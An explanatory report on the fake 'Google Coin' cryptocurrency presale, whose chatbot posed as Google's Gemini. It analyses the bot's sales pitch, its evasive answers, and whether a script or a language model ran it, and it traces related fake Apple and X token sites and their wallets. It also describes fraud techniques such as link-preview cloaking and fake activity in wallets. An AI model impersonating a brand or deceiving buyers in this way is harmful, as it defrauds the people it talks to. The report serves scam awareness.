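# The fake Gemini chatbot and the "Google Coin" cryptocurrency scam

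## The scam in brief and the terms needed to follow it

The "Google Coin" scam was a website that used a chatbot posing as Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to sell a nonexistent cryptocurrency. Visitors could ask the chatbot about the investment and get a forecast of their profits. Those who clicked "Buy" were asked to send Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, to an address the scammers supplied. Researchers at the security company Malwarebytes found the site while it was live. The only first-hand account of it is *Scammers use fake "Gemini" AI chatbot to sell fake "Google Coin"*, which Malwarebytes engineer Stefan Dasic published on 18 February 2026.

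Some accounts put the discovery in March because Fox News retold the story on 9 March, the date given in Blockchain.News' *Google Gemini Impersonators Push 'Google Coin' Scam* (2026). By then the story was almost three weeks old. ConsumerAffairs' *If a bot tries to sell you a new 'Google Coin'* came out on 19 February, and Jungco's *Scammers Use Fake Gemini AI Chatbot for Crypto Scam* (2026) followed a day later. Malwarebytes said only that it had found the site "recently". All of these outlets took their description of the site from Malwarebytes' single observation, so the repeated coverage does not strengthen the evidence.

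### Tokens and presales

A cryptocurrency is an entry in a shared record, called a ledger or blockchain. Many computers hold copies of the ledger, and cryptography makes it very hard for any one of them to rewrite it. US regulators use the wider term "crypto asset", which the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) defines as a digital representation of value on a cryptographically secured distributed ledger. (The SEC regulates securities such as shares, and the CFTC regulates commodity derivatives.) Everyday usage is looser. In an investor alert, the SEC treats "cryptocurrencies", "coins" and "tokens" as common names for the same class of thing. Here a token means a unit of a cryptocurrency that somebody is offering for sale.

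A presale is a sale of tokens before anyone can trade them on an exchange, the marketplace where people buy and sell cryptocurrencies. Honest projects hold presales to raise money. According to SoFi's *ICO Investing*, the creators typically sell early tokens at a discount, often to pay for further development. ICO stands for initial coin offering, the usual name for a public sale of new tokens. Some writers use "presale" only for a smaller round before the ICO, but the distinction doesn't matter in this case. Buyers accept a wait and a risk in return for a lower price.

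The exchange Coinbase opened a platform for such sales in November 2025, which shows how a genuine one works. Coinbase's *Get early access to upcoming tokens* explains that buyers read about the token, set aside USDC, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the dollar, and request an amount. An algorithm then allocates the tokens, and Coinbase returns any unused money. Built In's *Coinbase Launches New Platform for Token Sales* (2025) reports that Coinbase requires key disclosures from the project. Bloomberg's *Coinbase to Offer New Crypto Tokens to Traders Ahead of Listing* (2025) adds that issuers and their affiliates may not sell their own holdings for six months. This rule stops insiders from selling off their tokens to the public in the first rush of trading.

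The first project on the platform was Monad, a new blockchain. Coinbase counted 85,800 participants from 70 countries, who committed $269 million. Trading began on 24 November 2025. The Defiant's *Monad Launches Mainnet, MON Trades Near ICO Price* put the price that day at around $0.0254, after a brief high of $0.0286. The high was about 14% above the presale price, and at $0.0254 presale buyers had roughly broken even.

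A listing price is the price at which a seller says a token will start trading. The Monad figures show how unreliable such a statement can be. Once trading opens, the price depends on what buyers on the exchange will pay, which no seller knows in advance. The Google Coin chatbot nevertheless quoted a listing price of $27.55, about seven times the presale price of $3.95.

A presale suits fraud because a fake one can look much the same to buyers as a real one until the listing date passes. Someone buying a token that already trades can look up its price and see whether other people are managing to sell it. Presale buyers can't check these things because they are paying for a token that nobody can trade yet. Having to wait isn't a warning sign, since buyers in a real presale also have nothing to sell until the listing date. Legitimate sales can have discounts and deadlines too. Coinbase's own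 first sale, for example, was open for six days.

Buyers can check the seller. The SEC tells investors to ask whether a token sale counts as an offer of securities and, if so, whether the sellers have registered it, in which case the paperwork is in a public database. A missing registration does not prove fraud, because many of these sales have taken place outside existing regulatory systems, according to *Initial Coin Offerings (ICOs)*, a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. The notice also warns that buyers typically get no stake in the company. A seller who cannot name a company at all is more suspicious, and the Google Coin chatbot gave Malwarebytes no registered entity, regulator or licence number.

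The broker E*TRADE, drawing on SEC advice, notes that sellers may tell buyers they will be able to resell their tokens on an exchange even though no such market is guaranteed.

### Why nobody can reverse the payment

A wallet address is a string of characters that people send cryptocurrency to. It works much like an account number, but anyone can create one without showing identification to a bank, so the address alone does not reveal its owner. Bitcoin's ledger also makes every payment to an address public. This allows blockchain tracing, in which investigators follow money from one address to the next even when they cannot identify any of the owners.

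When a shopper pays a fraudulent seller by card, the money passes through the shopper's bank, a card network and the seller's bank. If the shopper successfully disputes the charge, the card network's rules let the shopper's bank recover the money from the seller's bank, which then has to collect it from the seller. This is possible because the companies between the shopper and the seller have authority over the payment.

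A Bitcoin payment has no bank or card network in the middle that can take the money back. The sender authorises the payment with a secret key, and the computers that run the network check it and add it to the ledger. Within about an hour it is effectively permanent. Only the person who controls the receiving address can return the money, and a scammer will not. Fox News noted that the victim has no customer support line to call and no refund process.

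Many people keep their cryptocurrency in an account at an exchange, which can stop a payment before it leaves. *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Coinbase says it blocked $4.7 million in attempted payments to a scam built around a faked likeness of Elon Musk. This one possible safeguard would have been available to a Google Coin buyer who paid from an exchange account, but not to one who paid with Bitcoin held in a private wallet.

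### The name "Gemini"

Gemini is Google's AI assistant, available through a website, a phone app and other Google products. Google also uses the name for the AI system that generates the assistant's replies. Malwarebytes says that Google has no cryptocurrency, has launched no presale and does not operate Gemini as a sales assistant on other companies' crypto sites. Fox News asked Google for comment but did not get a reply by its deadline.

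Gemini is also the name of a well-established cryptocurrency exchange founded by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss. The exchange has no connection with Google's assistant, and nobody has linked it to this scam. The chatbot's name may have sounded more natural than it should have to people who vaguely associated "Gemini" with crypto. It is unknown whether the scammers considered this.

Brand impersonation is posing as a known company or product to borrow its credibility. It takes almost no effort with a chatbot, because the site owner chooses its name, picture and greeting, and nobody has to approve the choice. As Malwarebytes puts it, "Anyone can name a chatbot anything." Asking the chatbot whether it is really Gemini does not help either, because the owner also decides how it answers. The name and sparkle icon on the Google Coin site were therefore evidence only of what the scammers wanted visitors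 to believe.

Scammers now often impersonate AI brands. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes fraudulent ads that imitate these assistants to take over advertisers' accounts.

Impersonating Gemini is different from using it, though criminals may do both. *Google sues Chinese scammers using Gemini AI for fraud* (Dent, 2026) covers a lawsuit in which Google accuses a cybercrime network of using the real product in a large scam operation. Press coverage of Google Coin sometimes confused the two. The headline of de Boer's article, *Scammers Are Using Gemini AI Chatbots to Push Fake Crypto*, suggests that Google's own system was selling the coin, although the article itself describes an impersonation. Malwarebytes reported no sign that Google's system had any part in the site.

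### A script, a language model or a person

From the visitor's side a chat window is a box that returns text. At least three quite different things can be producing that text.

A scripted chatbot follows rules to choose among replies its author wrote in advance. Any message containing the word "regulator", for example, might bring up a paragraph about transparency. Programs of this kind date from the 1960s. They can seem more responsive than they are because the prepared replies can have blanks for the program to fill in. A visitor to the Google Coin site who asked about 100 coins was told that $395 would become $2,755. A script could produce this seemingly personal forecast by multiplying two fixed prices by 100. When asked a question their authors did not foresee, scripted chatbots give a stock reply or an irrelevant one.

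A language model is an AI system that writes new text in reply to what it is given. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all run on language models. A model has learned from an enormous amount of text and can respond sensibly to questions nobody anticipated, in whatever language the visitor uses. The operator steers it with standing instructions that the visitor does not see, which might include a name, a sales pitch and a list of subjects to avoid. The weakness for a scammer is that a persistent visitor can sometimes get the model to ignore its instructions.

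ConsumerAffairs contrasted the Google Coin bot, which kept returning to the same selling points, with AI systems "that can be pushed off-script". The contrast is fair, but it does not identify the software, because a language model under strict instructions will also repeat itself.

The third possibility is a person typing. Ordinary customer-service chats often begin with a program and pass to an employee when the program can't answer a question, sometimes without any visible sign of the change. In a scam, the person who takes over to secure the payment is called a human closer. Malwarebytes suspected that one was involved because the bot referred harder questions to an unnamed "manager", though nobody reports having spoken to this manager. The German technology site heise wrote in *Scam* that the scheme probably does not work entirely without human help.

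Other retellings described the supposed closer's role more specifically. Jungco suggested that a human might step in to close larger payments, and ConsumerAffairs wrote that operations like this one can pass only their most promising leads to closers. Both are plausible, but Malwarebytes described neither and mentioned only the difficult questions.

These distinctions determine what the case illustrates. If the bot was a script, the Google Coin site was a conventional presale fraud that used an old kind of program under a fashionable name. If it was a language model, the scammers had software that could respond to each visitor's objections individually. The bot saved the scammers less labour the more a human closer had to do.

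### The source, and what it leaves open

Malwarebytes sells protection against sites like this one. Its products include antivirus software, a virtual private network and identity-theft protection. The Google Coin post recommends the company's free Browser Guard, which blocks scam sites, and ends with an advertisement for Scam Guard, which comes with a paid subscription. This is normal for the industry, as companies that sell protection against scams provide much of the public knowledge about them.

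Malwarebytes' commercial interest gives little reason to doubt the screenshots or the quoted replies, but more reason to be cautious about the general claims it based on them. For example, the company wrote that chatbots "entirely" remove the limit on how many victims a scam can handle, which is not quite consistent with its statement a few lines later that human operators can step in when necessary.

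Four questions remain for other evidence to answer.

- **What was the bot?** Malwarebytes called it AI throughout, and also described it as following a script. It did not identify the software.
- **Did anyone pay?** Malwarebytes gave no count of victims or payments. The headline by de Boer declares that victims "are falling for it", but the article mentions none.
- **Did the chatbot make the fraud more effective?** Malwarebytes thought it might be the most effective part of the scammers' toolkit. To test that, someone would have to compare the results with those of a similar site that had no chatbot, or that had human sellers.
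- **How common are such bots?** Malwarebytes expected to see more of them. The post itself documents one.

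## What Malwarebytes saw on the site

### The presale page

Malwarebytes did not explain how people reached the Google Coin site. Its researchers may have found the page before the scammers advertised it, or after thousands of people had seen it. The site had a clean, professional design that copied Google's style, with the "G" logo, navigation menus and a presale dashboard. Earlier scams had also used the name "Google Coin", and Malwarebytes thought people who looked it up might therefore believe the coin was real. A search could equally have turned up warnings about those scams.

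Under a banner reading "Trusted By Industry", the site displayed the logos of OpenAI, Google, Binance, Squarespace, Coinbase and SpaceX. None of these companies was involved in the project. Binance and Coinbase run large exchanges, so their logos may have led visitors to think the token would soon trade there. The other logos fit the story less well. OpenAI competes with Google and is unlikely to back its coin, and Google would not list itself among the outside firms that trust its own product. Whoever built the page seems to have collected famous names without much thought about how they fitted together.

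The dashboard showed the presale at "Stage 5 of 5", with more than 9.9 million tokens sold and a listing date of 18 February. Staged presales sell tokens in rounds, usually at a higher price each time, so a final stage implies that many people have already bought and that latecomers have one last chance. Malwarebytes called all of this "manufactured urgency". It published its post on the listing date itself. Nobody has reported what the site displayed after that date, which the scammers could have changed.

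Selling 9.9 million tokens at $3.95 each would have brought in about $39 million, or somewhat less if earlier stages were cheaper. It would be very odd for a sale of that size under Google's name to attract no news coverage until a security company found it. With a real token, an outsider could also look for the sales in the public ledger. Google Coin supposedly ran on a blockchain called "Google-Chain", which does not exist, so the scammers could set the sales counter to any number and there was no ledger to check it against.

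Apart from the chatbot, the page followed a familiar pattern. Silent Push's *New Finance Scam Discovered Abusing Niche X/Twitter Advertising Loophole* describes a similar presale of a supposed Apple token.

### The $395 forecast

The chatbot introduced itself as "Gemini — your AI assistant for the Google Coin platform". A green "Online" indicator appeared next to its name, like those ordinary websites use to show that staff are available.

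The researchers asked it, "Will I get rich if I buy 100 coins?" The bot replied with a forecast, which takes three steps to reproduce:

- **Cost in the presale:** 100 × $3.95 = $395
- **Value at listing:** 100 × $27.55 = $2,755
- **Growth:** $2,755 ÷ $395 = 6.97, which the bot rounded to "approximately 7x"

The arithmetic is correct, and the profit would be $2,360. But the growth is the same however many coins someone buys. A buyer of *n* coins pays $3.95 × *n* and supposedly ends up with $27.55 × *n*, which is always 6.97 times as much.

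The forecast therefore depends on the $27.55 listing price, which the seller made up. If a token opens at its presale price, 100 coins are still worth $395. If it opens 14% higher, the most Monad's token rose on its first day, they are worth about $450. Google Coin could not open at any price because there was no token to list.

The offer doesn't make sense from the seller's side either. A seller who knew that each coin would soon fetch $27.55 would be giving up $23.60 on every coin sold at $3.95, or about $234 million on 9.9 million coins. Such a steep discount would be reasonable only if the listing price were very doubtful, and the bot expressed no doubt about it.

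A multiple this large can tempt even suspicious people. Suppose a visitor thinks there is an 80% chance that the coin is worthless and a 20% chance that the forecast is right. A $395 purchase would then return an average of 20% of $2,755, or $551, which looks like a good bet. The purchase would break even if the forecast had about a 14% chance of being right. The visitor is wrong to give the forecast any chance at all, but the scammers only had to convince them that Google Coin might be real.

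Malwarebytes presented this exchange as an example of personal attention that used to require a human scammer in a Telegram chat. The calculation is a poor example, because the site's order form also worked out a payment for any number of tokens. But the chatbot also reduced a question about getting rich to multiplication, where a human adviser would have had to say that the coins might end up worth nothing.

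### From "Buy" to the payment request

Clicking "Buy" took visitors to a wallet dashboard that resembled a legitimate crypto platform. It showed balances in Bitcoin, Ethereum and "Google". Real wallet software reads a balance from the currency's ledger. Since "Google-Chain" had no ledger, the "Google" balance could only be a number supplied by the scammers. Listing it beside two real currencies made "Google" look like a real currency too.

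Visitors could order as many tokens as they wanted, and larger orders earned a bonus. It started at 5% for 100 tokens and climbed to 30% for 100,000. Malwarebytes did not specify what the percentages applied to, and the press read them in two ways. ConsumerAffairs took the bonus to be extra tokens, while heise called it a discount. The difference at the top tier is considerable:

| Reading of the 30% bonus | Buyer pays | Tokens received | Value at the bot's listing price | Growth |
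|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens (ConsumerAffairs) | $395,000 | 130,000 | $3,581,500 | 9.1 times |
| Discount (heise) | $276,500 | 100,000 | $2,755,000 | 10.0 times |

On either reading, the top tier cost as much as a house in many places. Few visitors can have had that much money, but the tier may have been useful even if nobody chose it, because an order of a few thousand dollars looks modest beside it. Far more people could afford the lowest tier, which began at $395, the purchase the researchers had asked the bot about.

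After a visitor placed an order, the site showed a Bitcoin payment request with a wallet address. The site could not take the money itself, so visitors had to send it from their own wallet or exchange account. Everything before that point, including the chatbot, served to persuade them to do so. Malwarebytes did not report making a payment, so nobody has described what a buyer saw next. The scammers could have credited the buyer's account with "Google" tokens, which might have convinced the buyer for some time that the purchase had worked.

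Apostol (2026), in *Malicious Gemini AI Chatbot Sells Fake Google Coin in Scam Campaign*, wrote that victims paid in "Bitcoin or Ethereum". The text of the Malwarebytes post mentions only a Bitcoin request, but Apostol may well be right. The post ends with a list of six wallet addresses for other investigators to look out for. Judging by their formats, they are for Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana, Tron, Dogecoin and XRP. Malwarebytes did not explain the five that aren't for Bitcoin. The simplest explanation is that the site could take payment in any of the six currencies.

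### How the bot handled doubt

The researchers then tried to find out who was behind the platform, as a wary customer might. The bot would not identify a registered company, regulator or audit firm, or give a licence number or even an official email address. A scammer could have invented all of these, but a false licence number is easy to look up and would give a visitor proof of fraud, while a refusal to answer leaves only a suspicion.

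The bot dismissed the researchers' concerns with vague talk of "transparency" and "security", and would not acknowledge that the project could be a scam. Sellers in genuine token sales usually warn at length that buyers may lose everything, so an assistant that cannot admit any risk is a bad sign.

When pressed further, the bot kept returning to four selling points, none of which explained who would receive the money. A "detailed 2026 roadmap" is a list of plans, which anyone can write. "Military-grade encryption" is an advertising phrase, usually for methods that ordinary phones and websites also use. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading a customer's data, but it doesn't stop the site's owner from stealing the customer's money. "AI integration" has no bearing on whether the sellers are honest. The only sign of the "growing community of investors" was the sales counter on the same site.

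Malwarebytes did not say how a visitor would reach the "manager" who was supposed to take the tougher questions. One heading in its post calls the AI "the closer", but the remark about the manager implies that a person closed the sale when it became difficult.

Apart from the answer about 100 coins, Malwarebytes quoted only short phrases from these conversations in its text, and it summarized the bot's refusals. Readers therefore can't tell how many times the researchers asked, or whether "refused" means the bot declined outright or just changed the subject. These details would help a lot in working out what kind of program it was.

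### What was running the bot

Malwarebytes published no technical evidence on this point, such as the chat window's code or the name of any outside service that supplied the replies. The only remaining evidence is the bot's behaviour, which fits more than one explanation.

The repetition fits a scripted chatbot well, since a program with few prepared replies has to reuse them. Such a program also cannot break character, because all its replies were written in character. The persona that the researchers saw as tightly controlled could have been a very simple program.

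A program using prepared replies would repeat them word for word, while a language model under strict instructions would probably make the same points in new sentences each time. Malwarebytes quoted only fragments of two to four words, which would look the same in either case. The company called the claims "scripted", but this doesn't show that the replies were prepared word for word, because it seems to have meant a sales script, which a telephone salesperson can also follow.

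The forecast is slight evidence that the bot was a simple script rather than a language model. An order of 100 coins qualified for the 5% bonus, so the bot could have offered 105 coins worth $2,892.75, or 100 coins for $375.25, but the answer that Malwarebytes reported included neither offer. A script that multiplied two stored prices would leave the bonus out, while a language model that had the full details of the sale would have been more likely to mention it. However, the scammers might not have included the bonus in a model's instructions, or the bot might have mentioned it in a part of the reply that Malwarebytes did not describe.

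The researchers' general impression suggests that the bot used a language model rather than a script. They found it "very convincing" and noted that it did not get confused when they pressed it. Simple scripted chatbots often get confused under this sort of questioning, and people who examine scam sites for a living would probably notice if many of the replies missed the point. By February 2026 a website owner could also add a language model to a chat window cheaply and without much technical skill, so scammers had less reason to write rules by hand. Malwarebytes cited an estimate that ties roughly 60% of the money flowing into crypto scam wallets to scammers who use AI tools, but that estimate covers the whole industry and does not show what software this site used.

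Either kind of program could have worked alongside a person. The "manager" is the only evidence for this, and it is weak because referring a question to a manager is a convenient way to end an awkward conversation, even if no manager exists. A person could also have typed some of the replies that the researchers took for the bot's. Malwarebytes did not report response times, which would help to rule this out, since long answers that arrive instantly at any hour almost certainly come from software.

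The chatbot seems somewhat more likely to have been a language model under fixed instructions than a script, mainly because such models had become so easy to use. The evidence from the site is too limited to settle the question, but a short test might have done so. The researchers could have asked for a summary of an unrelated paragraph, or switched to another language halfway through the conversation. A simple script would have given a stock reply, while a language model might have done what they asked or declined in words that referred to the request. Malwarebytes did not mention trying anything like this.

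### The claim that scammers used Gemini

Even if the bot was a language model, nothing published shows that it was Google's. Many companies offer models that could be used to imitate Gemini, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a freely downloadable one. Several headlines nevertheless blamed Gemini. A digest of a story from the security news site Dark Reading, *scam abuses gemini chatbots to convince people to buy fake crypto*, attributes the fraud to an operation that "uses Gemini chatbots". Apostol's headline refers to a "Malicious Gemini AI Chatbot", although the article correctly describes a custom bot posing as Gemini.

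Security Arsenal's *Hijacking Gemini* (2026) repeats the claim in its body text, saying that the site's assistant was "abusing the capabilities of Google's Gemini". The security vendor says attackers often copy the output of legitimate models or get access to a model with "jailbroken API keys". (An API key is a code that lets a program use a company's model.) But it concedes that the exact method "may vary". This is a guess about how scammers build such bots in general, and Security Arsenal offers no evidence about this one.

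An accurate headline would have said that scammers used Gemini's name and icon. If the bot had run on Google's own service, the company could have closed the account behind it and might have held records of the conversations. Google has no such control over someone else's software labeled "Gemini".

Google showed in the lawsuit that Dent covered in June 2026 that it will make this kind of accusation when it believes it has a case, but no comparable statement about Google Coin has appeared. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from the same month, has a section on AI-themed cryptocurrency scams. It covers fake token giveaways, fraudulent mining software and tutorials whose code empties the user's wallet, but not Google Coin or a fake Gemini assistant. The omission means little because the advisory describes only a few trends.

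Better World Technology wrote that "Google has confirmed" that it has no cryptocurrency and that Gemini is not selling one on other companies' sites, but those assurances came from Malwarebytes, not Google. Fox News, which Better World Technology lists among its sources, did not report a reply from Google.

### What the press added

Fox News' request for comment is the only independent inquiry these accounts describe. None of the outlets reported visiting the site, questioning the bot, finding a victim or tracing a payment. Some cited one another. For instance, Jungco credited ConsumerAffairs with observing that the chatbot acted as a sales representative, and Digital Watch with the point about staged milestones, which also appears in the Malwarebytes post.

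The retellings added details, most of them hard to trace. Fox News mentioned "countdowns" on the site. Malwarebytes' text describes a deadline but no countdown, though its screenshots may show one. Apostol wrote that the bot overcame scepticism "without human intervention", which leaves out the manager. Apostol also described a "wallet-connection interface", in which visitors link their own wallet to a site and may give it permission to move their funds. This would be more dangerous than what Malwarebytes described, which was only a dashboard and a payment request.

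CoinPro.ch, a Swiss cryptocurrency site, gives the most elaborate account, in which the scam usually begins with a social media advert or a manipulated search result. The bot then claims that Google is selling tokens to pay for AI infrastructure, and may warn that only 1.5% of them are left or that the price will jump in exactly 12 minutes. CoinPro.ch also mentions deepfake technology, "highly advanced language models" and warnings from unnamed security authorities. Its writers may have seen other sites of the same kind, but they cite no source, name no authority and show no example, so their account can't fill the gaps in the original one.

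### Victims and visitors

The Malwarebytes post identifies no victim, amount or transaction. The belief that people lost money to the site may come from the post's opening paragraphs, where Malwarebytes wrote that the bot's pitch "ultimately ended with victims sending an irreversible crypto payment to the scammers". Read literally, this means that some visitors paid, but it could equally describe where the pitch was meant to lead. heise understood it that way and wrote that the process was "intended to end" with a transfer. De Boer's headline reflected the literal reading. Aviatrix, a security vendor that lists Malwarebytes among its sources, even described a "major impact" on the internet industry.

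Malwarebytes wrote that a scam operation "can now deploy a chatbot" that engages hundreds of people at the same time, day and night. This describes what such software could do, but Fox News presented it as a fact about this particular bot, which "can talk to hundreds of people at once". Nobody measured the bot's capacity or how much it was used. Its capacity is less interesting than its use, because any ordinary web page can serve hundreds of people at once. The number of people who visited the Google Coin site is unknown.

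The post is good evidence for a narrow set of facts. Malwarebytes found a live site, talked with its chatbot and published screenshots. But this was one company looking at one site, and it didn't name an operator or date its visits. The test would have been difficult to repeat because the technical details at the end of the post omit the site's web address. Malwarebytes later changed the advertisement below the article but added no new findings.

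The six wallet addresses are the most useful lead in the post because public ledgers show what they have received. Malwarebytes did not report whether any money had been sent to them.

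## Similar presale sites and what their wallets show

### The fake Apple token

About nine months before the Google Coin post, a very similar website was selling a token that supposedly came from Apple. Silent Push, a company that tracks malicious websites, found the site on 1 May 2025 through an ad on X for the "Apple iToken". The ad's label gave CNN's website as the destination, but the link led to the presale.

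The scammers had used a known loophole in how X previews links. When someone posts a link, X's software visits the page to collect a headline and picture. The scammers sent that software to CNN and human visitors to their own site. Others had used the same trick in 2024 to pass off a crypto scam as a Forbes page. On 5 May the researchers found a second iToken ad, without the CNN disguise, which led to a nearly identical site at another web address. Paid posts like these are one obvious way people could have reached the Google Coin site.

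Visitors to the iToken site had to register before they could buy. PCrisk's *How to recognize fake "iToken" presale websites* reports that the form asked for a full name, email address, phone number and password. Even if someone registered and never paid, the scammers could approach them later with other scams or try the same password on their email account. Malwarebytes mentions no registration form on the Google Coin site.

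After logging in, visitors could choose among 22 payment options, which led to only 13 different wallet addresses. Several networks use Ethereum's address format, so the scammers could give the same address for nine of the currencies. Two others also shared an address. Offering many payment options therefore takes little effort, and their number is a poor guide to the size of an operation.

After a visitor placed an order, the site displayed a "Waiting for Payment" page. Silent Push does not report sending any money, but its researchers looked through the rest of the account. Their pending orders appeared under "Recent Activity", on a page where they expected details to appear after a successful payment. This is the best available indication of what a Google Coin buyer might have seen after paying.

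The account page also carried an invented quotation from Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, which included the words "Stage 3 presale is live at $4.5—next stop, $27.50". The quotation made the price forecast seem to come from Apple. The fake Gemini on the Google Coin site similarly made its forecast seem to come from Google, but visitors could also ask it questions.

### How researchers connect scam sites

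Silent Push then searched for related sites and found nearly 90, some of which dated from 2024. It used three main kinds of clue.

Scanning services record a fingerprint of each file that makes up a web page, such as a picture or a set of layout instructions. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the code, so two sites with matching fingerprints are almost certainly using the same file. A layout file from the site in the second ad was also on six other sites, all with names that resembled "iToken" or "iSale".

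**Shared icons.** Browsers display a small icon beside the name of each open page. The iToken sites used four such icons, three imitating Apple and one imitating X. A search for the four icons returned 82 results, including some sites the researchers had already found.

**Shared name servers.** A name server gives browsers the address of a website. Many sites use a large provider's name server, which reveals almost nothing about who owns them. One of the iToken sites used a name server with only 268 hosts, and the researchers recognized several of the other hosts as fake Apple or X token sites.

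Silent Push concluded that the sites all appeared to belong to one group, but the evidence for a common template is stronger than the evidence for a common operator. Scammers can sell templates to each other, and anyone can copy the visible parts of a website. The unusual name server makes a single group more likely, but unrelated customers can use the same small provider. A shared wallet address would have been much stronger evidence, since a scammer has no reason to send victims' money to a competitor, but the researchers found that each site had its own wallets.

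The total may also be slightly too high. The published list contains about 80 domain names and nine IP addresses. A few of the domains look like electronics shops or web developers' personal pages, which could have copied an Apple icon for harmless reasons. This does not cast doubt on the dozens of sites whose names combine words such as "token" and "presale".

Other reports link the network to a fake "X Token", supposedly a new venture of Elon Musk's. One web address on Silent Push's list also appears in PCrisk's *Avoid getting scammed by presale events for the fake X token*. Pandagle (2025), in *Fraudulent X Token and Phishing Websites in Crypto Scam*, lists the same address among sites that scammers promoted through verified X accounts in February 2025. One of those accounts had more than 20,000 followers and offered early buyers rewards including a trip to Mars. PCrisk shows another X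 Token site from June 2025, so scammers seem to have kept using the Musk version alongside the Apple version.

### Google Coin beside iToken

| | iToken, May 2025 | Google Coin, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presale price | $4.50 | $3.95 |
| Promised price | $27.50 | $27.55 |
| Promised growth | 6.1 times | 7.0 times |
| Stage | Stage 3 | Stage 5 of 5 |
| Rewards for buyers | Six status tiers, from Bronze to Legendary | Bonuses of 5% to 30%, depending on order size |
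| After ordering | "Waiting for Payment" page | Screenshot with the caption "Waiting for payment" |
| Chatbot | None described | "Gemini" |

Numbered stages and rewards for big spenders are common sales methods, and two scammers could easily have thought of them separately. The prices are harder to explain as a coincidence, because the two promised prices are only five cents apart and the X Token cost $3.95, the same as Google Coin. Neither figure has any natural connection with Google, Apple or X. Someone who reused a template and changed only the brand might well have left the prices nearly unchanged.

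The logos also suggest a link between the iToken and Google Coin pages. PCrisk saw the OpenAI and Squarespace logos on the iToken page, and both also appeared under Google Coin's "Trusted By Industry" banner. Squarespace, a website builder, is an odd company to boast about in a token sale. Its presence on both pages makes more sense if one banner was a modified copy of the other, which would also explain OpenAI's unlikely place among Google Coin's supporters.

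Reused templates often contain leftovers like this. Tenable's *Elon Musk and YouTube Advertising Scams* (June 2021) describes ads for a fake SpaceX coin that displayed the logo of Tesla, Musk's car company. The scammers had used the same design in an earlier campaign and apparently never changed the logo.

The Google Coin site was therefore probably derived from the X Token and iToken sites. The same group may have rebranded its own site, or another group may have bought or copied it. Comparing the sites' files and name servers could help show which happened, but outsiders would need the Google Coin site's web address to do that. None of the six wallet addresses in the Malwarebytes post matches any of the 13 for iToken, but this is only weak evidence against a common operator because the iToken group used new wallets for each site.

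The chatbot is the clearest difference. Silent Push mentioned no assistant that claimed to work for Apple, and it probably would have if there had been one, because its researchers registered an account, went through the purchase process and published screenshots of most of the pages. PCrisk describes no chatbot on the X Token site either. Somebody seems to have added the chatbot to an existing scam between May 2025 and February 2026.

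The basic scheme did not depend on a chatbot. The operators of the earlier sites kept setting up new sites and paying for ads without one, presumably because they expected to make money, though nobody has published figures on whether they did. A chatbot may have improved the results.

### Earlier "Google Coins" and other AI names

Malwarebytes gave no example of the earlier "Google Coin" scams it mentioned, and there seems to be no documented case. The closest is a Bitcoin giveaway scam that used Google's name but didn't invent a coin. According to Cryptonewz's *Bitcoin Scammers Failed to Profit from Attack on Google*, scammers took over the Twitter account of G Suite, Google's package of office software, and tweeted a promise to send back more bitcoin than people sent them. The tweet disappeared after about 15 minutes, and the scammers' wallet received nothing. A similar scam using the name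 of the retailer Target collected almost 5.9 bitcoin, then worth about $37,000.

Scammers began selling or giving away fake tokens under the names of AI companies well before 2026. Tenable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 Used as Lure in Phishing Email, Twitter Scams* describes how they promoted an OpenAI token on a copy of the company's website in March 2023. heise online's *Again* reports that in September 2024 scammers hijacked an OpenAI press office account and used it to announce a token called $OPENAI, promising its owners access to future test versions of the company's products.

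Scammers have also run fake presales using the names of Musk's AI company, xAI, and its chatbot, Grok. PCrisk's *How to avoid getting scammed by fake "xAI Token Launch" sites* covers one that claimed to combine blockchain and AI. MalwareTips' *Grok Token Launch Is a TOTAL Scam* describes sites with fake progress bars and a badge that falsely claimed an audit by CertiK, a firm that checks blockchain software. The Google Coin chatbot, by contrast, refused to name an auditor.

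In these cases, the AI brand helped attract buyers. The Google Coin site also used a supposed AI product, the fake Gemini chatbot, to sell the coin. No other published investigation of a presale site from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a chatbot used this way, but most fake presales are probably never investigated in detail.

### Whose money is in the wallet?

A week after the Google Coin post, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) described an operation with about 250 web domains. The company, which collects data on website registrations, traced money through some of the scammers' wallets. Nobody has published a similar trace for Google Coin.

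The researchers started with 60 suspicious sites that shared an analytics tag, a piece of code that reports visitor numbers to a particular account. About 11 were still working and displayed wallet addresses that the researchers could extract. Most impersonated Elon Musk or Donald Trump and promised to double any cryptocurrency people sent. A shared wallet address led the researchers to a second group of sites, which sold fake tokens in the name of real blockchain projects. One of these projects was Monad, which held a genuine presale on Coinbase in 2025.

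The two busiest Bitcoin wallets on the giveaway sites had received about 1.5 bitcoin between them, all from a single address. Anyone who looked up that total in the public ledger might have concluded that the scam was attracting many victims.

An exchange can pay out many customers' money from one address, so a single sender can represent many people. But this sending address had only six transactions, far too few for a busy exchange. The money also left the scam wallets within hours, and the payments from both later reached the same address. DomainTools concluded that the operator was moving its own money around, probably to make the wallets look active.

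The giveaway sites also displayed a list of fake incoming payments, which their code generated at regular intervals. If a visitor distrusted the list and checked the ledger, the operator's transfers would have seemed to confirm that other people were taking part. The ledger was accurate, but it records only which addresses sent and received money, not who controls them or why they paid.

DomainTools found more convincing signs of victims on one of the presale sites, which copied a project called MegaETH. It asked visitors to connect their wallets and then presented the payment as a purchase from a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. But the money went to an ordinary wallet, which had received two payments totaling 0.1521825 ether (Ethereum's currency), or about $300.

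The amounts help to show where the payments came from. The site's code appeared to take whatever sum a visitor entered and send 98.5% of it to the scammer:

- **First payment:** 0.1 × 0.985 = 0.0985 ether
- **Second payment:** 0.0545 × 0.985 = 0.0536825 ether

The two results add up to exactly 0.1521825. Both payments also contained a label for the site's "buy tokens" function, so they almost certainly went through the site's order form, but an operator testing the form could produce the same pattern. DomainTools thought the senders were ordinary users because one had received funds from Coinbase and the other had a history of using several blockchains. It calls the payments suspected in one passage and confirmed in another, but "probable" seems about right.

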